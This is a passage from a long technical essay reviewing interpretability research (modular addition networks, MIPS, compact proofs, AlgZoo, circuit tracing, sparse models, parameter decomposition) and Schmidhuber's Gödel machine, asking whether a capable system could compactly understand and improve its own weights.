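| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.967 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.395 |

Nanda and colleagues found several kinds of evidence for this account. The embeddings had sizeable components at only six frequencies (a circle's frequency is the size of its step in 113ths of a turn, such as 14), and later parts of the network used five of these. Of the 512 units, 433 closely followed a single frequency. The researchers then tested the account by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else cut its loss by 70%. When they replaced the scores with the cosine formula and fitted one coefficient for each circle, the loss on new pairs fell by about 80%.

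That last result is a small analytic improvement. The researchers understood which parts of the scores were noise, removed them, and got better predictions. The improvement had no practical value, since the network already answered nearly every pair correctly and one line of code can do the same task.

Knowing the algorithm also made it possible to work out what had happened during training. The network had memorised its examples after about 1,400 rounds. Over the next 8,000 rounds, its results on new pairs hardly changed, but removing the circles' frequencies did more and more damage to its answers on the training pairs, which showed that it was gradually coming to rely on the circles. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the results on new pairs improved sharply. Without weight decay or something similar, this improvement never happened. This fits Musat's theoretical link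 between small weights and simple functions.

The algorithm fits on a page, while the network's weights take up about 7.3 million bits at 32 bits each. But the difference is exaggerated because the network was far larger than the task required. A plain table of all 12,769 answers would take up only about 89,000 bits. A language model has much less spare capacity relative to everything it has to do, so there may be much less to remove.

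### Later corrections

Nanda and colleagues showed that the layer of 512 units produces the right cosines and sines, but not how it does so. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that similar networks may also use another method. The researchers trained networks to add modulo 59, where the answer is the remainder after division by 59, and varied how much the attention layer could respond to the inputs. With strong attention, the networks usually multiplied cosines and sines as described above, which the researchers called the Clock algorithm. With weak attention, many averaged the two embeddings instead.

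An ordinary clock face shows why averaging works. From the centre, the point halfway between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the point halfway between 0 and 4. The point halfway between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, at the other end of the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 4 on a clock, so this line corresponds to the answer 4. Every other answer has its own line. The areas around the lines look like pizza slices, which is how the Pizza algorithm got its name.

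Averaging fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't show whether the answer is 8 or 10. Using several circles helps, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, it got 32.8% of answers right, but with three circles it got 91.4%.

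Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks had embeddings that formed clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The researchers left the rest for future work. Their test for a clean circle was strict, so some of these networks may have been using untidy versions of the same algorithms.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each unit in a network's first layer, they say, similarly narrows down the answer to a group of numbers that are close together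 on one circle, and the network outputs the number that fits the most groups. They found this pattern in networks with up to four layers. The number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, so the description stays short for much larger versions of the task.

Attempts to extend the analysis to other tasks have been less reliable. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a general version of the algorithm that would also cover networks trained to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. McCracken and colleagues report that another team later examined networks trained in the same way on permutations and found a different algorithm, so even a detailed published account of a tiny network may be wrong.

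Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, finally explained the layer of units, though for Pizza networks with a modulus of 59 rather than for the original network. They found that the layer estimates the area under a curve, much as a student might by adding up narrow rectangles. Let s be the angle of the correct sum and z the angle of a possible answer. Then

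∫ max(0, cos(s/2 + φ)) × cos(z + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(s − z),

where φ runs over a full turn. Each unit has its own value of φ and contributes one rectangle. The area is proportional to the cosine that the network needs as a score, and the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of it.

Yip and colleagues also corrected the account of the Pizza algorithm. The Pizza formula explained only 86% of the variation in their main network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 98%, because most units also carried a weaker second signal at twice their main frequency. This signal helps when two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles with this effect but thought they mattered little to the network's answers. Nearly two years after the first account, researchers were still finding working parts in one of the simplest and most studied kinds of network.

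Multiplication took longer. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) reports that a network trained to multiply modulo a prime number uses all frequencies about equally, and does not attempt a full explanation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that this apparent disorder came from analysing the numbers in the wrong order. For a prime modulus, one can list every remainder except zero as a power of a single number. With a modulus of 7, the powers of 3 are:

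| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 6 by 5 modulo 7, one adds their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8. The powers repeat every six steps, so an exponent of 8 is equivalent to an exponent of 2, which corresponds to the remainder 2. This is correct, since 30 = 4 × 7 + 2. Multiplying numbers is therefore equivalent to adding their exponents, and when the numbers are ordered by exponent, the network's embeddings again contain only a few frequencies.

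The multiplication network had a compact algorithm, although people who looked at it in 2024 could reasonably have taken it as an example of step 2, a learned network without one. Finding the algorithm required a better choice of description. Mathematicians had known that description for centuries, but a network that judges Go positions may need one that nobody has invented.

### Automatic conversion into code

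All this work took a lot of human effort. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) automated the process for small recurrent networks. These networks read their input one item at a time and update a set of numbers, called the hidden state, after each item. The method, MIPS, turns such a network into a Python program.

MIPS first trains networks of various sizes to find the smallest one that does the task perfectly. The weights of this network usually look random, partly because many sets of weights compute the same function. MIPS therefore converts them into a simpler equivalent set and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

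MIPS then examines the hidden states. In a network trained to add binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the digit to write down and the digit to carry. In other networks, the states lay on an evenly spaced grid and represented whole numbers. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, for example, MIPS can subtract 0.2 and divide by 1.5 to get 1, 2, 4 and 5.

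Tables can now describe the network by giving the next state and the output for each combination of state and input. MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce these tables and writes the formulas into a program. For binary addition, a formula that works sets the new carry to 1 whenever at least two of the three digits being added are 1.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks, and it produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, and both failed on another 19.

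MIPS can fail in several ways. It is designed for networks whose hidden states consist entirely of bits or entirely of whole numbers, so networks that mix the two or use continuous values do not fit. For bits, it tries every way of matching clusters to combinations of bits, and the number of ways grows from 24 for four clusters to 40,320 for eight and about 21 trillion for sixteen. Its search for formulas covers a limited set of operations, so it may miss the right formula.

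None of these failures is good evidence that there was no compact algorithm to find. Michaud and colleagues drew up the list of tasks themselves, so each task has a short description, and they dropped tasks that their networks failed to learn perfectly. For the same reason, the successes reveal little about tasks with no short description. They do show that, for simple tasks, a program can recover an algorithm from a network without human help and without having seen human code. A system trying to understand its own weights would need to do something like this on a vastly larger scale.

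### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

The history of the Pizza algorithm raises the question of how to tell when an explanation is complete. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests testing an explanation by using it to prove how accurate the network is. A better understanding of the network can make the proof shorter.

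Someone who doesn't understand a network can still prove how accurate it is by running it on every possible input. For a network that finds the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, this would take about 16.8 million runs. Understanding how a network works can make the proof shorter. The four-weight network that removed minus signs multiplies the size of any negative input by 1.19 × 0.84 = 0.9996. Anyone who understands this can prove with one multiplication that the network's error is never more than 0.04% of the input, even though there are infinitely many inputs.

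*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in terms of a verifier, a program that takes the weights and a proposed explanation and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Because the verifier uses the real weights, the guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, although it will be weak.

A proof can also be short because it leaves things out, but then it guarantees less. For example, proving that a network is right at least 0% of the time takes no work. Gross and colleagues therefore considered both the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee. They wrote proofs for small transformers that find the largest of several numbers, using different amounts of understanding of the networks, and found preliminary evidence that more understanding allows shorter proofs. The strength of the guarantee indicated how well an interpretation matched the network.

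Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their account of modular addition. These are rough figures for their main network:

| Method | Amount of calculation | Error in the estimated area |
|---|---|---|
| Run the layer on every pair | 228 million multiplications | 3% to 5%, measured |
| Use the explanation | 69,000 steps | At most 48% to 70%, guaranteed |

The explanation makes the calculation about 3,300 times shorter, but the guaranteed limit is more than ten times the real error. Some rectangles are too wide and others too narrow, and these errors partly cancel out. Yip and colleagues saw this but didn't know how to account for it without a much longer calculation.

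Gross and colleagues ran into a similar problem, which they called "compounding structureless errors". An explanation accounts for most of the values in a network's weights, but it leaves small remainders with no visible pattern. If 100 remainders of 0.01 with random signs are added to a sum, they will typically change it by about 0.1. But a proof has to allow for them all having the same sign and changing the sum by 1, unless it checks each one, which makes it longer. The next layer can then magnify this overestimate and add its own.

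This noise matters for step 2. A list of random remainders has no short description, so an exact description of the weights may have to be long even if the algorithm is compact. Removing the noise from the original modular addition network improved its answers, so an engineer could safely ignore it. But a guarantee has to account for the noise, and the proof may be long for reasons unrelated to the algorithm. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might settle for arguments about what typically happens. ARC made a similar allowance in its no-coincidence conjecture.

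Gross and colleagues studied networks with only attention layers, and one part of the proof remained hard to shorten. They reported that the proofs had not led to any new kind of insight, so the method has so far been more useful for grading explanations than for finding them.

### A network with 432 weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The largest that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

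ARC has a demanding definition of understanding. Its researchers apply the matching sampling principle to a network's accuracy, so an estimate calculated from the weights has to be as good as one from random tests that use the same amount of computation. For a network that is right about 95% of the time, 10,000 random tests would typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points.

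To judge whether a network is fully understood, ARC also counts how much of the explanation remains surprising. A check that could equally well have come out either way adds one bit. ARC's smallest worked example is a network with ten weights that finds the smaller of two numbers, with about one error in 13,000 cases. The explanation relies on 14 yes-or-no facts about the signs and sizes of the weights (14 bits), four comparisons (4 bits) and two pairs of quantities that agree to within about one part in 2^11 (22 bits), for a total of 40 bits. ARC considers the network fully understood if this total is no more than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and it seems plausible that this condition holds here.

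The network with 432 weights reads ten numbers and has to say which position holds the second largest. It has 16 units and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out what some of the units do. Two of them, numbers 2 and 4, jointly keep track of the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 takes on the sum of both units' previous values. Unit 4 takes on the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. For an input that begins 3, 5, 4, 7, this gives approximately:

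| New number | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum (largest so far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Units 6 and 1 use these values to find what the largest number would be if one particular recent number were left out. Unit 7 finds the largest with every number included. All three also subtract the latest number. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the second largest then becomes the maximum. In the example, leaving out 7 gives 5, while leaving out any other number still gives 7.

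The other eleven units are harder to explain because most have strong connections to many others. ARC's description of the five units is also only approximate, and its researchers have not worked out how the small errors add up, so they cannot explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time rather than, say, 90%. They say that estimating its accuracy as well as random testing does would be a major research breakthrough, and have published the problem as a challenge.

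Several readers have made some progress on the challenge. One found a formula that closely predicts the activity of four units from the two largest numbers so far and the time since the largest one appeared. Another found that the network makes no mistakes if all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero, which suggests that the other eight cause its errors by interfering. None of this work has yet produced the estimate that ARC asked for.

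The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard they are to explain. The network with 432 weights is harder to explain than the one with 227,000, partly because the two projects used different standards. Nanda and colleagues called their network fully reverse engineered when a formula matched its behaviour, though they had not explained how the layer of units worked. ARC would not accept that as a full explanation. The modular addition network also does the same thing five times, once for each circle, so most of its weights repeat a pattern, while the smaller network has little room for repetition.

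### What known algorithms can and cannot show

Every task in these studies had a known short algorithm before anyone trained a network on it, so the researchers could compare the networks with known mathematics. The studies show that networks can learn compact algorithms, but step 2 concerns capable minds, which must also handle tasks with no known short algorithm. Lillicrap and Kording could accept every result on modular addition and still doubt that anyone will find a short account of how to play Go.

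AlgZoo is more troubling for critics of the argument. Finding the second largest number takes a few lines of code, yet nobody has fully explained how a network with 432 weights does it. As with Wolfram's rule arrays, a short algorithm for a task does not guarantee a short explanation of a network that learned the task. ARC considers understanding its small networks practically a prerequisite for fully understanding language models, which can easily do the same tasks.

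Improving a network by analysing it may require much less than a complete explanation. ARC's researchers had explained only five of the trained network's 16 units when they built a better network by hand, extending the idea of leaving out one number at a time. The hand-built network is right 99% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the trained one. However, it is larger, with 22 units and about 726 weights, and its designers knew exactly what it was supposed to compute.

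## How much of a large language model has been explained

Language models are much harder to check than these small networks, because nobody has a complete list of what one can do, and nobody could test one on every possible text. Researchers have still traced how language models produce some of their answers, but Step 2 concerns the whole model, so it matters how much of its behaviour these explanations cover.

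### More concepts than units

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. One probable cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own pattern of activity across many units. Two numbers, for example, can represent three concepts:

| Concept | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
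| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a network can multiply each of the two numbers by the matching number in the concept's row and add the products. If only A is present, this gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and the rule that turns negative sums into zero removes the two false readings. If A and B are both present, their rows add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The network can still detect both, but each measures only about 0.5. If all three are present, the rows cancel out and no information is left. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once, which is usually true of a short stretch of text.

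Researchers break a model's activity into patterns called features. To find them, they often train a sparse dictionary, a second network that learns to reproduce the activity of the first by adding up a few patterns from a long list. Training adjusts the list and penalises both inaccurate copies and the use of many patterns at once. Researchers can then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

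### Tracing an answer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic used features to follow a language model's computation from the prompt to the answer. They trained a kind of sparse dictionary called a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts what a model's layers of ordinary units will output. They replaced those layers with the transcoder but kept the original attention layers, which move information between words. For any one prompt, they could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. They drew these contributions as a network of arrows called an attribution graph.

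*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital city, and these combine with the Texas features to produce "Austin". There is also a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

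The graph describes the model with the transcoder in it, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph's account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the original model identifies the state as a step towards naming the capital.

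Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say, what they found was only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the transcoder could stand in for the original layers:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
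| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Error in reproducing the layers' output | 11.5% | 21.7% |

With the transcoder in place, the 18-layer model's most likely next token matched the original's for half of the test prompts. The researchers left out prompts that the original got wrong and those where it was at least 80% confident, so the match on ordinary text may be better. The transcoder error was nearly twice as large for Haiku, the more capable model, even though its transcoder had three times as many features. Larger transcoders reduced the error in both models.

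To study one prompt, the researchers add the missing activity back in. The output then matches the model's exactly, but the graph contains "error nodes" whose origin nobody can trace. When they gave Haiku a request for malicious software in which some words were scrambled, almost all the nodes for those words were error nodes. The graphs also don't show how the attention layers determine which parts of the text to use. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Haiku picked the letter next to an option it had already marked as correct, but not how it had identified 1945.

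Adding two numbers below 100 is easier to check, because there are only 10,000 possible problems. To add 36 and 59, Haiku works out the last digit along one path, using features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", and the rough size of the sum along others. The paths combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit but the wrong last one. Column addition can be described in a few lines, but 2,931 features were prominent in the 18-layer model on problems of this kind. The AlgZoo networks showed a similar mismatch between a simple task and a complicated mechanism.

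A full description in terms of features would also be long. A 60-character label for each of Haiku's 30 million features would fill 900,000 pages, without describing how the features are connected. The dictionary of features is probably longer than it needs to be. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active for all of them, so one concept was apparently split among many features. A better dictionary might be much shorter, but nobody knows by how much.

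### Models trained to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models to be easier to understand from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. Their sparsest models kept only about one weight in a thousand, so each unit had few connections.

The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its loss on the task at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

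The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either type, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the closing mark is single or double.

Another circuit determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, which is less than the 0.1 that a single bracket gives among 10. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Finding a fault by understanding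 the circuit is the first half of an analytic improvement.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have not managed to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. To get around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe this work as preliminary.

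The 20 tasks are a tiny part of what even these small models do, and the researchers worked out the circuits for only three of them by hand, taking about a day for each. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Gao and colleagues accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This makes the models easier to understand, but it doesn't produce a compact description of them, because explaining each weight takes more space than listing it.

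### Dividing up the weights

Features describe a network's activity, while step 2 is about its weights. Methods called parameter decomposition split the weights into parts, so that only a few parts matter for any given input. The first version, from early 2025, needed too much computing power to be practical. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq and Braun, 2025) reduced the computation needed but still worked with small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied an improved version to a complete, though very small, language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

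The method writes each layer's table of weights, or matrix, as a sum of simple pieces. Each entry in a piece is the product of one number for its row and one for its column, so a piece with 768 rows and 768 columns takes only 1,536 numbers to write down. A second network learns to estimate which pieces the model needs at each point in a text. The researchers then switch off the other pieces, wholly or partly, and penalise any change in the model's output.

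Switching off all the seemingly unneeded pieces together is not a sufficient test, because their effects can cancel out. If one piece adds 3 to a result and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, even though the model uses both. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore switch pieces off in many combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible.

They ended up with 9,972 pieces in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at any point in a text. Many of these pieces were active on recognisable kinds of text. To see how much of the model they had captured, the researchers compared its loss with that of the original at earlier stages of training:

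| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training after which the original was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every piece rated at all necessary | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces rated more than half necessary | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Most of a training run goes into the last small reductions in loss, so even a small difference in loss matters. A model made only of the pieces that the method identifies as necessary has a similar loss to the original, but is only about as good as the original was after a tenth of its training. Other methods do no better on the few comparisons available. Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier case in which a sparse dictionary with 16 million features replaced just one layer of GPT-4, and the model became only as good as it had been after 10% of its training.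 This is a serious problem for self-improvement, because a system that rebuilt itself from such an explanation would lose most of what its training had achieved.

The explanation also fails if someone searches hard enough for harmful combinations. After 20 rounds of searching, the output had changed moderately, and after 160 it bore little relation to the original's. Bushnaq and colleagues say that a good explanation need not survive every such attack, and they don't claim to know exactly how much it should survive.

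The complete description is about as long as the weights it describes. The matrices that the researchers divided up contain about 28 million weights. Each of the 9,972 pieces takes between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, for a total of between 15 and 38 million. The 205 pieces needed at one point in a text take less than 800,000 numbers, or under 3% of the weights. The model's handling of one word therefore has a much shorter description than the model. This helps someone trying to repair a particular mistake, but Step 2 could still be true of the model as a whole.

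### What a model can put into words

The parts of a model may also differ in how much they matter. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for activity inside a model that the model could report in words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in activity would affect the model's chance of producing each word in its vocabulary, either immediately or later on, and averaged this over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word, which researchers can use to list the words most strongly present at any point. They use the name "J-space" for the activity that a few of these patterns can describe.

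In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying out a sentence about a painting. Across the layers, the list first contained "arithmetic", then "nine" and finally "seven", none of which appeared in the output. In another, they asked the model to think of a sport, and it chose soccer. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern before it answered, it said "Rugby".

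The J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variation in any layer's activity. To test whether this small part was special, Gurnee and colleagues split the activity that represents a concept into the part inside the J-space, typically 6% to 7% of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the inside part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the much larger outside part.

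Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using its J-space, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning abilities. This gives some support to the suggestion that the part of a mind that most needs improving may be small compared with everything it knows. But a list of words shows only the intermediate results of reasoning. It shows that the model got from nine to seven, but not how the layers did the subtraction, and most of that work may happen outside the J-space. The method also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its lists for the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable.

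### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Researchers who accept these results disagree about what the findings will lead to. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was optimistic in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay published a month after the circuit-tracing work. He thought that within five to ten years researchers would probably be able to examine a model for problems much as doctors use a brain scan, but he worried that AI might become extremely powerful before then.

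Amodei's optimism has some basis, since researchers went from explaining networks that add two numbers to tracing answers in a commercial model in about two years. But the larger error for Haiku suggests that more capable models are harder to explain, so better methods may only keep pace as models improve. Amodei's goal is also more modest than refuting step 2, because a scan can reveal a problem without explaining how the rest of the model works.

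Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott took the opposite view in *The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability* (2025). They argued that AI models are complex systems, so people should not expect to reduce them to small, understandable mechanisms, and that years of trying had produced little of practical use. They recommended starting from large-scale patterns in a model's activity instead. Their view is close to Loosemore's position on designing minds, and to step 2.

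The best evidence against Hendrycks and Hiscott is that explanations of small mechanisms have led to correct predictions, such as the answer "Sacramento" and the mistakes with long lists. Past failures may also reflect poor methods, as they did with the network that multiplied numbers. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that the successes are selected cases, and Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are a biased sample. The J-space doesn't clearly support either side, because it is a large-scale pattern of the kind Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend looking for, but researchers found it by calculating effects through the model's layers.

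In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning away from full reverse engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, was the first author of the original study of modular addition. The team now prefers to start with a specific safety problem, try the simplest method that might help, and measure whether it does. The main risk is that this approach can only measure progress on problems people have already thought of, while a full explanation might reveal others. The team's decision is about how to spend limited time, so it doesn't imply that a full explanation is impossible. It counts slightly against step 3, because the team expects partial understanding to be useful.

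### Using AI to do the explaining

Some of the difficulty is the amount of work. A person who spent one minute on each of Haiku's 30 million features would need 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Many copies of an AI system could do this quickly, and researchers have begun to automate it.

*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a method in which a language model reads a prompt, such as the one about Dallas, and writes four or five similar prompts about other things. Comparing a feature's activity across these prompts helps show what the feature responds to. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process. It calculates which inputs affect each part of a model and which outputs that part promotes. It then sorts the parts into groups and has a language model describe each group. Its test case was questions about state capitals, for which people had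 already found the two-step mechanism by hand. The test therefore shows whether a program can repeat a known analysis, which is easier than explaining something new.

In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that labels written by people were generally more reliable than automatic ones. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but people's labels were not very reliable either. The researchers at first thought that one feature responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They noticed the mistake because they could look at every possible addition problem. An AI system that labels features for something vaguer, such as when to refuse a request, could not check every case and would have to test its labels by experiment.

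More labour will not help much if researchers are dividing models into the wrong parts. Gao and colleagues suspect this is what holds automated interpretability back, and they hope sparse circuits will provide better parts. AI systems might also find better parts themselves, but that is much harder research than writing labels.

No person could use an explanation 900,000 pages long, but an AI system could search it whenever it needed to. Step 3 would then fail even if step 2 were true, provided that the explanation was accurate enough to predict the effects of changing the model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this kind of accuracy by making the same changes in the original model and in the simplified version behind their graphs. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, scoring about 0.8 for matching direction, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences grew from layer to layer,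 and many layers later the predictions were much worse.

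## Self-improvement by proof and by direct editing

A system that edits itself needs a way to tell helpful changes from harmful ones. The strictest rule would be to make a change only after proving that it will help. In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Jürgen Schmidhuber described a computer that follows this rule. It can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that looks for proofs. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied formulas that refer to themselves.

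### How the Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. One, the problem solver, receives inputs and chooses actions. It can be any existing learning program, even a poor one. The other, the proof searcher, looks for improvements to the software as a whole.

To compare two versions of itself, the machine needs a utility function, which gives every possible situation a number. Schmidhuber's typical choice is

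u = expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of the machine's life.

Suppose the machine has 1,000 time steps left and earns a reward of 2 per step. A rewrite would take 100 steps, during which the machine earns nothing, and would then raise the reward to 3 per step. The total reward would be 900 × 3 = 2,700 with the rewrite and 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 without it. With only 150 steps left, the totals would be 50 × 3 = 150 with the rewrite and 150 × 2 = 300 without it, so the machine should not make the change.

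The proof searcher begins with axioms, which are statements it takes as true. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what earns a reward, what the designers know about the environment, the utility function, and the initial software itself. A program can contain a complete description of itself without contradiction, just as some programs print their own text. The search then goes like this:

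1. The searcher runs a small program called a proof technique. This program builds a proof by writing down axioms and combining earlier lines according to the rules of logic. It can also add facts that it reads from the machine's memory. It can't write anything else into the proof, so if the axioms are true, every line is true.
2. The proof technique also writes a candidate rewrite, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.
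3. A checking instruction looks at the last line of the proof. The machine needs a line of the form "u(run *switchprog* at time t) > u(carry on without it at time t)".
4. If the line has this form and there is enough time left before t, the machine waits until t and hands control to *switchprog*.

Carrying on includes continuing to search, so the right-hand side already counts any better rewrite the searcher would find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, meaning that making it now is worth more than waiting for another. A rewrite that damaged the machine's ability to improve itself later would lower its expected reward, so the proof covers later rewrites too.

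Testing could not offer the same guarantee as proof, because fully testing how a program performs over the machine's lifetime would take that entire lifetime. Earlier systems by Schmidhuber and his colleagues improved themselves by search rather than proof. They measured the rate of reward and undid any self-modification that had not been followed by a lasting rise in it.

The proof searcher also searches blindly at first. Schmidhuber's version divides its time among all possible proof techniques and gives longer ones a smaller share. If the programming language has 16 instructions, a technique of 20 instructions gets about one part in 16^20, or 10^24, of the time. If that technique takes one second to run, the searcher needs about 40 million billion years to finish running it. Schmidhuber calls the searcher optimal up to a constant factor, because this slowdown doesn't grow with the difficulty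 of the problem. He points out that the machine could remove much of the slowdown by rewriting its searcher, but it has to find the first rewrite with its original searcher. Designers can also start the machine with a better searcher.

### What it could prove about a large network

Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of one part of the proof searcher and takes almost no time to install. The proof only has to show that making the change has higher utility than not making it, without calculating either utility. Neural networks allow similar changes. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, removing the unit saves computation and can't affect any output. A Gödel machine could prove this without analysing what the network has learned.

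Proving that a change will improve the network's answers is much harder. The proof has to cover the rewards the network would receive in every situation it might encounter, so it needs axioms about those situations. A language model's skill depends on countless regularities in how people write and what they write about, and nobody has stated these as axioms. A very general axiom, such as "the environment follows some computable law", is easy to state but almost useless for proving that a particular change will help the model write better programs.

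Even with perfect axioms, the proof would have to limit what the changed network does on untested inputs. The compact proofs researchers have written give only loose guarantees, even for tiny networks. Suppose a change raises a network's accuracy from 80% to 81%, but the best available proofs only show that each version is right at least half the time. The machine can't prove that the new version is better, so it keeps the old one. A proof covering only the inputs where the two versions differ might be tighter, but finding those inputs is a verification problem of the kind that Katz and colleagues proved can be NP-complete.

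Schmidhuber accepts that a machine with limited resources has to ignore any improvement it can't prove useful in the time and memory available. He thinks this should not worry anyone, because if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "humans cannot do much either". This describes machine learning poorly, since engineers routinely change a training procedure, measure the result and keep the change if the result is better, without a proof that it will help.

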